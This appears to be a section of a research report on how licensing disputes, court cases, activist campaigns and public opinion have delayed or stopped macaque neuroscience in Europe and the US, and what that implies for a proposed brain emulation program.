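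Another authority might still reach a different result on the same facts. *Güterabwägung bei Tierversuchen* (2011), a Swiss text on weighing interests in animal experiments, explains that the law requires the authority to do this weighing but lets it decide the outcome. In Zurich, the veterinary office and the health department reached opposite conclusions on the same two applications within five months.

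### Bremen's first attempt to end macaque research

Andreas Kreiter has studied vision and attention in macaques at the University of Bremen since the late 1990s. His experiments involve the usual head restraint, fluid rewards and electrodes, and the city-state of Bremen licensed them for ten years. In 2007 its parliament resolved to aim for an end to invasive macaque experiments when the current licence expired, and the governing parties included this in their coalition agreement. The health authority refused a new licence in October 2008.

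Kreiter continued the experiments under interim court orders while he challenged the refusal. In May 2010 Bremen's administrative court annulled the refusal and told the authority to decide again (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, 2010). The higher administrative court ruled in December 2012 that the experiments were compatible with German animal protection law. According to the University of Bremen's *Macaque Experiments*, the court cited Kreiter's major contribution to research and found the stress on the animals tolerable. The Federal Administrative Court rejected the authority's last challenge on 20 January 2014, and the city then had to permit the experiments (DRZE, *Basic research on primates in Bremen*).

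The dispute had lasted more than five years. It had started with a political decision to end the research, which is not a ground for refusing a licence under German law. German authorities must license any project that meets the legal conditions, however unpopular the work is.

### The second refusal and the 2026 court order

When Kreiter applied to extend his licence some years after 2014, Bremen's officials delayed their decision until he went to court again. In February 2022 the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2022) found their scientific objections poorly supported and criticised them for ignoring his recent results. The University of Bremen quotes the court as finding that the health senator had "knowingly and unlawfully delayed" the decision. Bremen later allowed the work for one more year, until the end of November 2023.

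In August 2023 Kreiter applied to continue for another five years, using the 16 macaques he already had and ten new ones. The official commission on animal experiments recommended approval, and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment found that no alternative method could answer his research questions. The authority still refused in November 2023, rating the suffering as severe and the expected benefit as low.

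The court temporarily overrode this refusal in April 2024 and, after the authority had rejected Kreiter's objection, did so again on 2 March 2026. The new order, by the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2026), examines the authority's expert reports in detail:

- One expert on the monkeys' suffering worked for an association that wants to abolish all animal experiments. The court refused to use any part of her report, because a reasonable applicant would doubt that she was impartial.
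- The state's animal welfare commissioner added up points for operations, thirst and restraint, and concluded that the total burden was severe. She had invented the scoring system herself, and the court did not find that experts generally accepted it.
- A pathologist examined the heads of five monkeys that had died. She said she could not tell whether they had been in pain without records of their behaviour, health and medication.
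- An expert on the value of the research sent the authority a draft. Someone, apparently at the authority, marked passages in it, and he later deleted his ethical objections. The authority had not shown him earlier reports that praised Kreiter's work.

The court found that it could not yet judge either the suffering or the benefit, so it did not rule that the experiments were justified. Instead, it compared the consequences of wrongly stopping the work in the interim with those of wrongly letting it continue. Stopping would damage a long series of data, and Kreiter would lose funding and experienced staff. Continuing would add to the monkeys' burden, but most of them had already been through the worst operations.

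The order lets the research continue until five months after the judgment in the main case, unless the refusal becomes final earlier. Kreiter may buy the ten new monkeys, train them and examine them without surgery, but may not operate on them to prepare them for recording.

### Why Bremen came out differently from Zurich

The Bremen authority asked the court to treat the Swiss ruling as evidence that such experiments cause severe suffering. The judges declined, noting that the Swiss court had not assessed the suffering itself and had only found no reason to question the lower court's severity grade. They added that the Zurich commission had opposed the Swiss project, while the Bremen commission had recommended approval.

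Swiss and German courts also differ in how closely they review official decisions. The Swiss judges deferred to the expert commission and would have departed from its advice only for good reasons. German judges fully examine the burden on the animals and, since a change of law in 2021, the importance of the research. An authority that relies on a weak expert report is therefore much more likely to lose in court in Bremen than it would have been in Zurich.

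The most important difference for emulation is how the two countries treat distant benefits. In Germany, basic research ranks equally with the other permitted purposes. The Bremen judges require some possible benefit to people, animals or the environment, but they don't require the applicant to show that a medical use is likely soon. They would still consider how valuable the benefit is, how much the project would contribute to it, and how long it would take. The distant benefits of emulation might therefore count for more in Germany than in Switzerland, although AI safety would remain a speculative benefit.

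Kreiter's record also helped him. In a 2011 report, an expert ranked German research groups in Kreiter's field, including his, in the top tenth worldwide, and the higher court relied on that report. A new emulation team would have no comparable results unless it recruited an established laboratory.

Another risk is being unclear about the purpose of the research. Doctors Against Animal Experiments (Ärzte gegen Tierversuche) complains that Kreiter's side sometimes defends the work as basic research and sometimes as a route to treatments. Both can be true, since basic research may lead to treatments. But a brain emulation program would invite the same complaint if it described its monkey tests as basic science in licence applications and as AI safety work in funding appeals, so it should give the same explanation in both.

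### The suspension of LightUp in Italy

An experiment can also stop after an authority has approved it. LightUp, a project of the universities of Turin and Parma funded by the European Research Council, concerned people who lose part of their sight through damage to the visual cortex. Some of them can still react to objects they do not consciously see, an ability known as blindsight. The researchers planned to train six macaques, damage part of the visual cortex on one side of each brain, and study how the monkeys regained some use of the blind area.

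Italy's health ministry authorised the project in 2018, and the animal rights group LAV challenged the decision in court. In January 2020 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, suspended the experiment and asked the ministry for evidence that no alternative existed. A lower court rejected LAV's case later that year, but the Council of State suspended the work again in October while it considered the appeal. In February 2021 it ruled in favour of the project.

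The Italian researchers won their case, as Kreiter did in 2014, but the courts' interim decisions differed. The Bremen court let Kreiter's laboratory keep working because stopping would do lasting damage, while the Italian court stopped the experiment because an operation on a monkey's brain cannot be undone. An emulation program would start in the same position as the Italian experiment, with healthy monkeys and no data to lose.

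LightUp also had a clear group of patients who might benefit. An emulation project could not identify such a group, so it would be unwise to expect an Italian court to treat it more favourably.

### The Dutch plan to redirect money

In the Netherlands, the main pressure on primate research has come through government funding. The education ministry pays a large part of the costs of the Biomedical Primate Research Centre in Rijswijk, one of Europe's largest primate centres. The centre breeds macaques and marmosets and mainly studies infectious and other serious diseases.

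Parliament has pressed for less monkey research there for years. In the late 2010s the government agreed to cut the centre's animal experiments by about 40 percent by 2025. In early 2025 the lower house amended the education budget so that the centre would spend a growing share of its public grant on research without animals, and none of the grant on monkey experiments from 2030.

As of 2026, that deadline is four years away. The vote did not make monkey research illegal, and one year's budget cannot bind later parliaments, so a new majority could slow or drop the plan. The centre could also look for other funders. But a breeding colony needs a steady income, and few breeders would enlarge one when their main funder has said it will stop paying.

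The plan would therefore affect an emulation program mostly through the supply of monkeys and trained staff. Dutch scientists who record from the macaque visual cortex work elsewhere, notably at the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience in Amsterdam, and can still apply for licences. A program with its own money could in principle take over the costs in Rijswijk, but that would revive work that parliament had voted to wind down.

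### Case-by-case licensing in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom regulates animal experiments through the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986. A laboratory needs a licence for the building, one for the project and one for each person who carries out procedures. The Home Office, the interior ministry, weighs harm against benefit before it grants a project licence. Parliament amended the Act in 2012 to match the EU's rules, and most of those rules have stayed in force since the country left the EU.

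Basic research is a permitted purpose in Britain, but an applicant who wants to use monkeys must show that no other species would do. British laboratories have long recorded from awake macaques under these rules. An emulation team would face much the same questions as in an EU country, but from a single national authority. Decisions are therefore more predictable than in Germany, where each state has its own authority, but an applicant who is refused cannot apply to a different authority within the country.

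The courts have been reluctant to substitute their own judgment for the Home Office's. In 2007 the High Court agreed with a campaign group that officials had rated the severity of brain experiments on marmosets at Cambridge too low, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2008. This reluctance protects a licensed project from legal challenges, but it would also make a refusal harder to overturn than in Bremen.

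On 11 November 2025 the UK government published a strategy on replacing animals in science, supported by £75 million. It aims eventually to end the use of animals in all but exceptional circumstances. The firmest commitments concern safety and drug testing. By 2030, for example, the government wants to cut the use of dogs and primates in certain studies of how drugs move through the body by at least 35 percent. The strategy sets no date for ending basic research on monkeys and does not change the legal test in the 1986 Act.

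A licence for the ten-macaque test therefore remains possible. But as the alternatives improve, the Home Office will have better grounds to ask why the team can't use human tissue or recordings from patients. A project that applied in 2030 might need much stronger evidence that monkeys were necessary than one that applied today.

### How much delay a crash program should expect

The table lists the disputes, with times measured to the final ruling, or to March 2026 for the Bremen case that was still open then.

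| Case | Who decided | Main ground | Time | Did the research go on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, 2006 applications | Federal Supreme Court, upholding the canton | Uncertain benefit, closeness of monkeys to people, dignity | 3 years 8 months from application | No |
| Bremen, 2008 refusal | Higher administrative court; a federal court rejected the last challenge | Important research, tolerable stress | 5 years 3 months from refusal | Yes, under interim orders |
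| Bremen, 2023 refusal | Administrative court, interim order only | Unreliable evidence, harm from stopping | More than 2 years 3 months from refusal | Yes, but without surgery on new monkeys |
| Italy, LightUp | Council of State | Authorisation was lawful | About a year from first suspension | Stopped, then cleared |
| Netherlands, Rijswijk | Parliament | Policy of moving to research without animals | Plan runs from 2025 to 2030 | Yes, with public money due to end |

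These cases are unusual. Ärzte gegen Tierversuche's *ÄgT-Journal 2/2026* (2026) reports, as a criticism, that German authorities still approve more than 99 percent of animal experiments. That figure covers all species, and most experiments are far less controversial than brain surgery on monkeys, but it still suggests that an ordinary application is much more likely to take months than years.

An emulation program would be more exposed to disputes than an ordinary project, because it would be conspicuous and might need many licences. If it divided the sample of 182 macaques into 18 projects, and each had a one-in-ten chance of a serious dispute, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85 percent. The one-in-ten figure is only an assumption, but even a fairly small risk per project makes a dispute likely across a large program.

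A suspension like LightUp's would use up a tenth of a ten-year pause. A dispute as long as Zurich's would use up more than a third and might end in a refusal. If a new team was refused a licence, waited as long as Kreiter did for his first final court victory, and then needed three years for training and recording, it would have its results more than eight years after the refusal.

Interim orders like Bremen's would help a new team very little, because all its monkeys would still need implants. Since April 2024, the Bremen orders have let Kreiter record from animals that already had implants, but not operate on new ones. Under the same terms, a new team could get its monkeys used to a primate chair and teach them simple tasks, but could not fit head posts or record from neurons.

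The program could reduce this risk by working with laboratories that already have licensed projects and trained monkeys, provided the authority approved the changes. It could also apply for licences before the pause begins and divide the five-area test between countries, with two macaques for each area. A dispute in one country would then delay the results for only one or two areas.

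## Campaigns against primate neuroscience

Campaigns can lead a laboratory to give up monkey research even when it has every licence it needs. Nikos Logothetis gave it up in Tübingen in 2015, after undercover footage of his monkeys appeared on German television, although no authority had withdrawn his permits. Elsewhere, campaigners have used prosecutions, planning objections, requests for records and pressure on university boards, and a few people have used threats and firebombs.

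Many of the groups involved want to end all animal experiments. They often start with monkeys, which attract far more sympathy than mice. DW's *Animal testing at odds with German public opinion* (2015) calls monkeys the flash point for German protests, although they make up a tiny fraction of the animals used. An emulation program could therefore expect even a few monkeys to draw more protest than all its mice.

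### The Tübingen footage

Logothetis directed a department at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. His team recorded from macaques' brains while scanning the animals, to find out how MRI signals relate to the activity of neurons.

In 2013 and 2014 an animal carer at the institute secretly filmed the monkeys. He was working with SOKO Tierschutz, a German animal rights group, and the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection (BUAV), now called Cruelty Free International. Stern TV broadcast footage on 10 September 2014. Bennett, Jentsch and colleagues (2018) write in *Open Letter Regarding the Max Planck Society's Actions* that he filmed more than 100 hours over about six months, and that viewers saw less than 20 minutes. The footage showed dark fluid leaking from head wounds, a monkey that seemed to be vomiting, and monkeys shut in chairs with only their heads sticking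 out.

Cruelty Free International's *Monkey experiments at Max Planck Institute, Germany* alleges that staff kept monkeys without water for days, and that some of the animals drank their own urine. It also alleges that staff pulled monkeys from their cages with poles attached to collars and clamped them by the neck while they recovered from sedation, and that some head wounds became infected with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. The group asked the German government to suspend all the institute's licences for monkey research and hold an independent inquiry. It also objected to the research itself, calling work on macaques' brains wasteful and its relevance to people highly speculative. David Attenborough and Jane Goodall supported the campaign.

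Logothetis replied in the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Positions and Statements to Soko Tierschutz and BUAV Claims*. Stella, the sickest monkey in the film, was partly paralysed, which can happen when an electrode damages a blood vessel. He had seen such paralysis four or five times in more than 30 years. The carer had filmed Stella while vets were trying to save her. Most of the "blood" on another monkey was normal wound fluid, which surgeons let drain because monkeys can't wear bandages. Only eight of the 42 monkeys took part in behavioural experiments, and he denied that any of them had ever been severely thirsty. He also thought the carer had made some monkeys turn in circles by standing too close to their cages.

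The Max Planck Society sent Stefan Treue, head of the German Primate Center, to inspect the laboratory. He found experienced staff, close veterinary supervision and no serious shortcomings, according to the Max Planck Society (2014). Treue does monkey research himself, so campaigners had some reason to question his independence. But Science reported in 2015 that the state's animal protection authorities also found no serious violations.

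The inspection did reveal weaknesses. The vets had almost as much work as they could handle, and nobody watched the monkeys at night after surgery. The institute promised extra vets, night staff and a full-time manager with veterinary qualifications, and said it would keep computer records of the food available. It stopped using poles in training and agreed not to apply for new primate experiments until it had made the changes.

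The lack of night staff was the most serious problem. Logothetis said that vets always gave enough painkillers to last until morning, but a new bleed could still go unnoticed overnight. The footage led to better care, although the inquiries did not confirm the campaigners' portrayal of the laboratory as cruel.

Campaigners later publicised official 2009 dissection reports on six of the institute's monkeys. Eurogroup for Animals' *Primates exposed to severe suffering in brain research experiments in Germany* argues that the monkeys' skull and brain injuries must have caused excruciating pain for months. Dissection is good evidence of injury but weaker evidence of pain, a limitation that also came up in the Bremen licence dispute.

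### Logothetis's decision and the criminal case

Staff at the institute received insults and death threats after the broadcast. Peter Thier, who led a neuroscience centre at the University of Tübingen, defended Logothetis in an open letter that December. In *Pointless Torture of Experimental Animals by Tübingen Neuroscientists?* (Thier, 2014), he admits that biomedical researchers had made a major mistake by avoiding attention and hoping that the protests would pass.

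At the end of April 2015, the Max Planck Society announced that Logothetis would finish his approved monkey experiments and then work only with rodents. In a letter that Nature quoted, he blamed both the "never-ending stream of abuse" from activists and the slow response of scientific organisations. More than 2,000 scientists signed a declaration of support within 48 hours, according to the University of Tübingen's *Solidarity with Neuroscientist Professor Nikos* (2015), and the total eventually reached 4,858, but by then he had already made his decision. According to The Local, Tübingen's Green mayor, Boris Palmer, called the decision a "serious setback for research" and expected the remaining experiments to take two or three years. Eurogroup for Animals says the monkey work ended in 2017.

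Meanwhile, prosecutors had opened an investigation in January 2015. *Max Planck Society's actions raise serious concerns about leadership* (2018), by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, quotes an account of it from the newspaper Die Zeit. The prosecutors accepted innocent explanations for most of the footage. The remaining allegation was that the researchers had waited too long to kill three sick monkeys. The investigating prosecutor wanted to close the case, but a more senior office intervened because at least one of the monkeys might have suffered badly.

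In February 2018 the district court confirmed that it had issued penalty orders against Logothetis and two colleagues. A penalty order lets a German court impose a fine without a trial unless the accused objects. The researchers objected, and the court set a trial for 7 January 2019. Speaking of Research's *Nikos Logothetis is finally vindicated* (2018) reports that two of the three monkeys had recovered after treatment and staff had killed the third.

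The trial would have depended on the difficult judgement of when to kill a sick monkey, since killing it too early destroys an animal that might have recovered and waiting too long prolongs its suffering. The defence commissioned a report from the Ruhr University Bochum, and based on it the court's director said the drug treatment seemed to have had a reasonable chance of success for a time. On 19 December 2018 the prosecutors, defence and court agreed to end the case in return for a payment. Cruelty Free International's *Monkey brain researchers receive fine* describes the sum as having four or five digits.

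Both sides claimed too much, because a payment of this kind is neither a conviction nor proof of innocence. The lawyer Christina Patt explains in *Der geplante Prozess zu Affenversuchen am Max-Planck-Institut vor dem Amtsgericht Tübingen* (2019) that the legal provision explicitly leaves the question of guilt open. A trial would have tested the Bochum report in public, and Patt objects that the public never saw it. She also questions whether a university that had itself done monkey experiments until a few years earlier was a suitable choice.

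In January 2020 Logothetis announced that he was moving his research to China with several colleagues. By January 2026 he was directing the International Center for Primate Brain Research in Shanghai and had received an award from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology's *Prof. Nikos Logothetis from Center for Excellence in Brain Science* (2026).

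The campaign ended the monkey work in one department, but other laboratories in Tübingen continued to use monkeys. In an interview with Schmidt (2015), *Brain researcher justifies animal experimentation*, Andreas Nieder of the university's neurobiology institute accepted that experiments can burden the animals but defended monkey research as a last resort.

### Whether the Max Planck Society failed him

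The dispute over the Max Planck Society concerns its response to the footage and its 2018 decision to remove some of Logothetis's management functions. Logothetis (2018) accuses the society of being "deafeningly silent" when its public support could have changed opinion. He says he spent nine months trying to discuss a defence of the research with the society's leaders, and that they left most of his letters unanswered.

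On 11 September 2014, the day after the broadcast, the society criticised the editing of the film, defended the science and condemned the death threats, so Speaking of Research was wrong to claim later that the society took almost a week to support him. But on 15 September the society said it would decide how to proceed only after the inspection, and three days later it announced the halt to new applications while praising the research. Scientists receiving death threats may well have seen this as doubt.

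The Max Planck Society also provided practical help. In *Confidence in us must never be called into doubt* (Max Planck Society, 2018), its president, Martin Stratmann, says the society paid for an experienced crisis manager for several months and arranged for the institute to hire a facility manager, an animal welfare officer and a public relations adviser. According to a separate open letter (Max Planck Society, 2018), the society also paid for legal help and security for Logothetis and his family, and took successful legal action against illegal online videos.

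Logothetis disputes how sincere this support was. He says Stratmann told a private meeting that he would not pay "a cent" for Logothetis's research, and that the society refused to back other group leaders who wanted to continue monkey work with their own funding. Nobody can check the first claim against published documents. The second would be more important if true, because it would mean the society let one scientist's decision end the work of others. The society says Logothetis made the decision alone and against its advice.

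In October 2017, with a penalty order expected, Stratmann asked Logothetis to stop performing and supervising animal experiments until the case was over. He refused. When the order came, the Max Planck Society suspended him from both but let him keep choosing research questions, analysing data and publishing. In the *FENS-SfN Joint Statement on the Treatment of Professor Nikos Logothetis*, Europe's and America's main neuroscience societies protested that the Max Planck Society was treating him as guilty before he could defend himself.

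Stratmann answered that Logothetis was innocent until proven otherwise, but that the society could not ignore a court's order. The society also said that the department had failed to separate responsibility for animal welfare, animal care and experiments. Logothetis replied that the regional authority had approved the arrangements.

An employer can reasonably remove someone from animal work during a criminal case without deciding that he is guilty. The society's decision to cancel a visit by the institute's scientific advisory board is harder to defend, because it also affected researchers whom nobody had accused. The society offered junior group leaders a written evaluation instead.

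Logothetis had given up the monkey research almost three years before the suspension, so the suspension cannot explain why it ended. The threats and his belief that the society would not defend the work are better explanations. The society gave him money, lawyers and advisers, but not the unconditional public defence he wanted.

*Statement of the MPG on the discontinuation of proceedings against Nikos Logothetis* (2019) reports that the Max Planck Society restored his duties after the case ended and announced a separate animal facility with its own vet and independent welfare officers. If the society had created this structure before 2014, it would have had less reason to suspend him. An emulation program could set up such a structure from the start and agree in writing who will speak for a researcher under attack, who will pay for security, and what will happen if prosecutors bring charges.

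### Silver Spring and the change in American law

The methods used in Tübingen go back at least to 1981. That year Alex Pacheco, who had recently co-founded PETA, volunteered at a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland. There the psychologist Edward Taub was cutting the nerves that carry feeling from monkeys' arms to find out whether the animals could learn to use limbs they could not feel. Pacheco photographed filthy cages and untreated wounds, and brought in vets and scientists at night as witnesses. Police then raided the laboratory and took 17 monkeys.

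Taub said Pacheco had staged some scenes and let conditions deteriorate while Taub was on holiday. A judge convicted Taub of failing to provide adequate veterinary care for six monkeys. After a second trial only one conviction remained, and Maryland's highest court overturned it in 1983 because the state's cruelty law did not apply to federally funded research. By then Taub had lost his federal grant.

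The campaigners lost the prosecution but helped to change the law. Another scandal, over videotapes that activists had stolen from a head-injury laboratory in Pennsylvania, added to the pressure. In 1985 Congress responded to poor care in one or two places by requiring every laboratory that the law covered to look after the psychological well-being of its primates and to set up a committee to oversee animal care.

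Taub later used what he had learned from monkeys to develop a therapy in which stroke patients have to use their weaker arm. The experiments were useful, but this does not excuse the state of the cages. A program that let its standards of animal care slip could likewise lose its funding, even if its science was sound.

### Why Oxford built its laboratory and Cambridge did not

Around 2000 the University of Cambridge planned a large centre on the edge of the city for research on monkeys' brains. The local council refused planning permission, partly because protests at the site could endanger the public. After a public inquiry, a planning inspector also advised against the centre. The deputy prime minister, John Prescott, overruled both in November 2003 and gave permission.

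The university abandoned the project two months later because it had become too expensive and uncertain. The expected cost had risen from about £24 million to £32 million, partly because of security, and campaigners who had lost the planning decision were preparing another legal challenge.

Some of the same campaigners then turned to Oxford, where builders had started on a new laboratory to house monkeys and many other animals. In July 2004 the main contractor withdrew after its shareholders received threatening letters, and building stopped for 16 months.

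Oxford obtained a High Court injunction that restricted protests near the site and hired new builders whose names it kept secret. In 2005 Parliament made it a crime to threaten a company's business partners in order to harm animal research. The next year, 16-year-old Laurie Pycroft started a group called Pro-Test, and hundreds of students, scientists and residents marched in support of the laboratory. The university finished the building in 2008. A court later sentenced a leader of the main protest group to ten years in prison for conspiring to commit arson.

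Oxford was in a better position than Cambridge because construction had already started. It also planned to move animals out of older facilities, so it could argue that the new building would improve their lives. But the laboratory survived mainly because the university kept paying for it while the courts and police dealt with the threats. An emulation program that expected to build a primate centre would need to set aside money for delays. It could avoid some of the risk by using existing buildings.

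### Attacks on researchers in Los Angeles

At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), extremists attacked people, unlike the campaigners at Cambridge and Oxford, who fought over buildings. In June 2006 somebody left a firebomb meant for a primate researcher on her elderly neighbour's doorstep by mistake, but it did not go off. Dario Ringach, who studied vision in monkeys, had already faced demonstrations at his home. That August he emailed activists "You win", promised to stop his monkey research, and asked them to leave his family alone.

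Extremists continued their attacks, flooding one scientist's house and leaving an incendiary device at her door. The university obtained a court order against several activists and groups in 2008, and California passed a law to protect academic researchers, but in 2009 extremists burned the car of David Jentsch, who studied addiction. Jentsch responded by organising a public rally for animal research, which hundreds of people attended. Nine years later he helped write the open letter in support of Logothetis.

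The university continued animal research, but the protection came too late to keep Ringach working with monkeys. An institution can survive attacks that drive out individual scientists, but an emulation program could lose a year or more if one of its few experienced monkey surgeons or trainers left.

### Neuralink and the use of public records

Neuralink is a private company, but it did its early monkey experiments at the University of California, Davis, which has to release many of its records to the public. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a group that campaigns against animal experiments, requested these records and sued to get more. In February 2022 it complained to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that failed implants, infections and a surgical glue had caused monkeys extreme suffering.

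Neuralink replied that it had killed two monkeys as planned at the end of experiments and six more on vets' advice. Of the six, one had a surgical complication involving the glue, one had a faulty device, and four had suspected infections. The records did not prove that the experiments were unlawful, but because of them the company had to explain deaths it might otherwise have kept private.

In December 2022 Reuters reported that Neuralink employees blamed pressure to work faster for mistakes that had killed more animals than necessary. In one experiment the company implanted devices of the wrong size in 25 of 60 pigs. The USDA said in 2023 that it had found no breaches of animal welfare rules except a 2019 incident that Neuralink had already reported.

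The complaint about haste is the most relevant to an emulation program, which would also be working against a deadline. Neuralink could continue because it had private money and moved its animals to its own premises, where campaigners could not use public records laws to obtain its files. A state-backed program that worked through universities would have less privacy. Moving the work to a private contractor might keep records from campaigners, but it would also make the program look as if it had something to hide, and employees could still talk.

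### Political pressure in Oregon

The campaign against the Oregon National Primate Research Center shows how far lawful pressure can get. PETA and the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine pressed state politicians and the public, ultimately to influence the university's board. In January 2026, during an advertising campaign against the centre, the board held its first public discussion of closing or shrinking it (OPB, 2026).

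Researchers campaigned too. According to The Transmitter, a group called Oregon Voices for Biomedical Research put up billboards, one of which was modelled on a 1971 video game and read "You have died of disinformation".

In July the board unanimously adopted its compromise, which will shrink the monkey colony. The colony has 4,500 monkeys, according to *OHSU board greenlights plan for fewer monkeys in research, investments in alternatives* (Templeton, 2026). A week earlier the university's president, Shereef Elnahal, had told staff that if the board agreed, "a bill to close us would not be in play". EARA reports that he based this on private conversations with legislators. The prospect of a law was enough to influence the board without campaigners getting one passed.

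The decision could change the centre's finances as well as its research. In *Resolution No. 2026-07-27* (2026), OHSU expects the centre to give up its status as a national primate research centre if it can secure enough other funding for its infrastructure. That status brings a base grant of $13.7 million. The university also wants a timetable for ending its own subsidies for primate research.

Neither side got everything it wanted. In Soffes (2026), *No Sanctuary at Oregon’s National Primate Research Center*, Rise for Animals complains that the plan does not state how fast the colony will shrink or how many experiments will continue. Christopher Kroenke, a neuroscientist at the centre, told The Transmitter that the outcome was a step forward compared with six months earlier. Projects that are already funded can finish.

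### Lawful advocacy and intimidation

PETA's lobbying in Oregon and the firebombings in Los Angeles were both meant to end experiments on monkeys, but only the lobbying was legitimate. People are entitled to publish evidence, complain to regulators, object to planning applications and ask politicians to close a laboratory. These methods are not intimidation, even when they set a program back by years. Threats, arson and attacks on homes are crimes whatever the laboratory has done.

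Undercover filming is harder to judge. In 2014 the Max Planck Society called the Tübingen footage unlawful, but four years later it explained that it had not pursued the people responsible because German law protects undercover filming when there is a public interest. The society also accused the undercover carer of filming Stella, who was sick, instead of immediately calling a vet. If so, that was a serious failing even if the film was lawful, because an infiltrator who sees a sick animal has a duty to get help.

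Blaming every threat on the groups that published the footage would also be unfair. In Stratmann (2015), *This must not set a precedent*, the society's president says that the abuse came anonymously by email and social media. The groups may have benefited from it without organising it. But Stratmann describes the campaign and the threats as parts of one problem, which makes it easier to dismiss criticism that deserves an answer. For example, the institute did need night staff, regardless of who sent the threats. A program should report threats to the police and answer evidence about its animals on the merits.

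### What separated the projects that survived

| Case | Main pressure | Response | What happened to the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Spring, 1981 | Undercover evidence, prosecution | Funder withdrew the grant | Stopped |
| Cambridge, 2004 | Planning objections, security costs | University withdrew | Never started |
| UCLA, from 2006 | Attacks on homes and cars | Court order, state law, rally | One researcher stopped, others continued |
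| Oxford, 2004–2008 | Threats to builders, protests | Injunction, secret builders, public support | Laboratory opened after a delay |
| Tübingen, from 2014 | Undercover film, threats, criminal case | Practical help, later a suspension | Stopped in one department |
| Neuralink, from 2022 | Public records, complaints | Company defended its work | Continued |
| Oregon, 2025–2026 | Advertising, political pressure | Board compromise | Continues on a smaller scale |

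Institutional backing seems to have mattered most. Oxford and Neuralink kept paying for their projects, while Cambridge withdrew even though it had won planning permission. The University of Bremen has supported Andreas Kreiter through his long licence dispute. In 2014 ten leading German research organisations defended a neuroscientist targeted by an advertising campaign, as the Society for Neuroscience's *German Research Agencies Condemn Animal Rights Attack on Neuroscientist* (2014) reports. Outside support helps less if a researcher does not trust his own employer, as Logothetis found.

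Legal protection works well against intimidation, and Oxford might not have finished its building without it. But it doesn't stop lawful films, requests for records or politicians who want to close a laboratory. In Silver Spring and Tübingen, campaigners used the law against the researchers.

The evidence on whether openness helps is mixed. Logothetis published details of his procedures, invited politicians and a television channel into the laboratory, and says he offered the authority a key. This did not protect him, though it may have helped him keep the support of colleagues, who had seen the laboratory. At Oxford and UCLA, supporters of the research organised in public, but only after the worst intimidation had begun. A program would do better to explain its experiments before anyone attacks them, because a reply to shocking pictures rarely reaches everyone who saw them.

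Good animal care deprives campaigners of their strongest evidence, but it can't remove the risk of a campaign. At the rates in the laboratory records that SCHEER cites, 182 macaques would develop about 70 infections around implants, and staff would have to kill about 20 of the monkeys early to end their suffering. Better techniques should lower both numbers, but an undercover carer would still find something distressing to film. The program would then need records showing that staff had noticed each problem quickly and treated it properly.

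These comparisons come from a few famous cases, which are a biased sample. Journalists rarely write about a small protest that changes nothing, or about a scientist who quietly decides not to apply for a licence. Eurogroup for Animals lists similar experiments still under way in Bremen, Göttingen, Magdeburg, Marburg and Frankfurt, and at three other institutes in Tübingen. Suppose campaigners targeted 50 laboratories, five of them stopped, and the press covered those five and five that continued. Half of the laboratories in the press would have stopped, compared with one in ten of all those targeted.

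The cases also differ in country, decade and type of experiment, and seven are too few to show how much each factor contributed. They are good evidence of how campaigns work, but a poor basis for estimating how often campaigns succeed. Even a reliable success rate for campaigns against ordinary laboratories might underestimate the risk to an emulation program, which would be more conspicuous.

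## Public attitudes and the case an emulation program would have to make

Politicians, funders and university boards respond to public opinion, so a conspicuous program would need more public support than an ordinary laboratory does. Opinion on animal research is hard to summarise because survey answers vary greatly with the animal, the purpose and the wording of the question. None of the surveys described here covered brain emulation, so any claim about how the public would judge it is inferred from questions about other research.

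### What Americans say

Every May, Gallup asks Americans whether various practices are "morally acceptable or morally wrong", regardless of whether they should be legal. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of medical testing on animals reached a record low in the poll of 1–17 May 2026. The Washington Times (2026) puts the figure at 45 percent. An earlier Gallup analysis shows that almost two-thirds of Americans found such testing acceptable in 2001.

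*Public Opinion Reaches a Tipping Point on Animal Testing*, published by the anti-vivisection group NAVS, reports that 48 percent of Americans now call animal testing morally wrong, outnumbering those who find it acceptable for the first time in Gallup's series. Gallup asks only about 750 people each question, with a margin of error of five points, so the three-point lead could be chance, but acceptance has fallen almost 20 points since 2001, which is too much to be chance. Republicans are only eight points more accepting than Democrats, compared with a gap of 55 points on abortion, so an emulation program could not count on either party's voters to defend it.

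Pew Research Center asks whether people favour or oppose the use of animals in scientific research, without naming a purpose. Its *Americans are divided over the use of animals in scientific research* (2018) reports 47 percent in favour and 52 percent opposed, from a sample of more than 2,500 people (Speaking of Research, *52% of American public opposes the use of animals in scientific research*, 2018). In 2009, 52 percent were in favour and 43 percent opposed. In 2014, 60 percent of men and 35 percent of women were in favour, according to Pew's *Opinion About the Use of Animals in Research*.

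*Public Release Survey Findings and Methodology* (Ipsos, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Of 2,011 adults questioned online on 10–12 June 2026, 53 percent accepted the use of animals in biomedical research if no reliable animal-free method exists, while 20 percent did not. Half accepted it for brain and nervous system conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, blindness and autism when there is no other way to study them. A quarter said it is never okay.

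Oregon Voices for Biomedical Research, a group that defends the Oregon primate centre, commissioned a survey on animal research. Its *Survey Finds Strong Support For Biomedical Animal Research* (2026) describes strict opposition as a minority view. The results support this, but the questionnaire began by explaining how animal research helps people and never mentioned monkeys. Gallup and Pew gave no such explanation and attached no conditions to their questions. Many Americans probably dislike animal experiments in general but accept them when a sick person would benefit and nothing else would work.

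The Ipsos result on public funding is awkward for a state-backed emulation program. Only 47 percent supported spending tax money on animal research even when the research has a clear health benefit, and 23 percent were against.

### British, European and German surveys

The best British survey series was official. For *Public attitudes to animal research in 2018* (2018), Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,011 people aged 15 and over in person in August and September 2018. Sixty-five percent could accept animal research for medical purposes if there was no alternative, and 56 percent accepted it for understanding the human body. When the question covered all types of research, 37 percent accepted it and 39 percent did not. Half thought that medical research should use animals only for life-threatening or debilitating diseases.

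The government has not repeated the survey. A minister told Parliament in February 2025 that it had lapsed during the pandemic (Parallel Parliament, *Medicine*, 2025).

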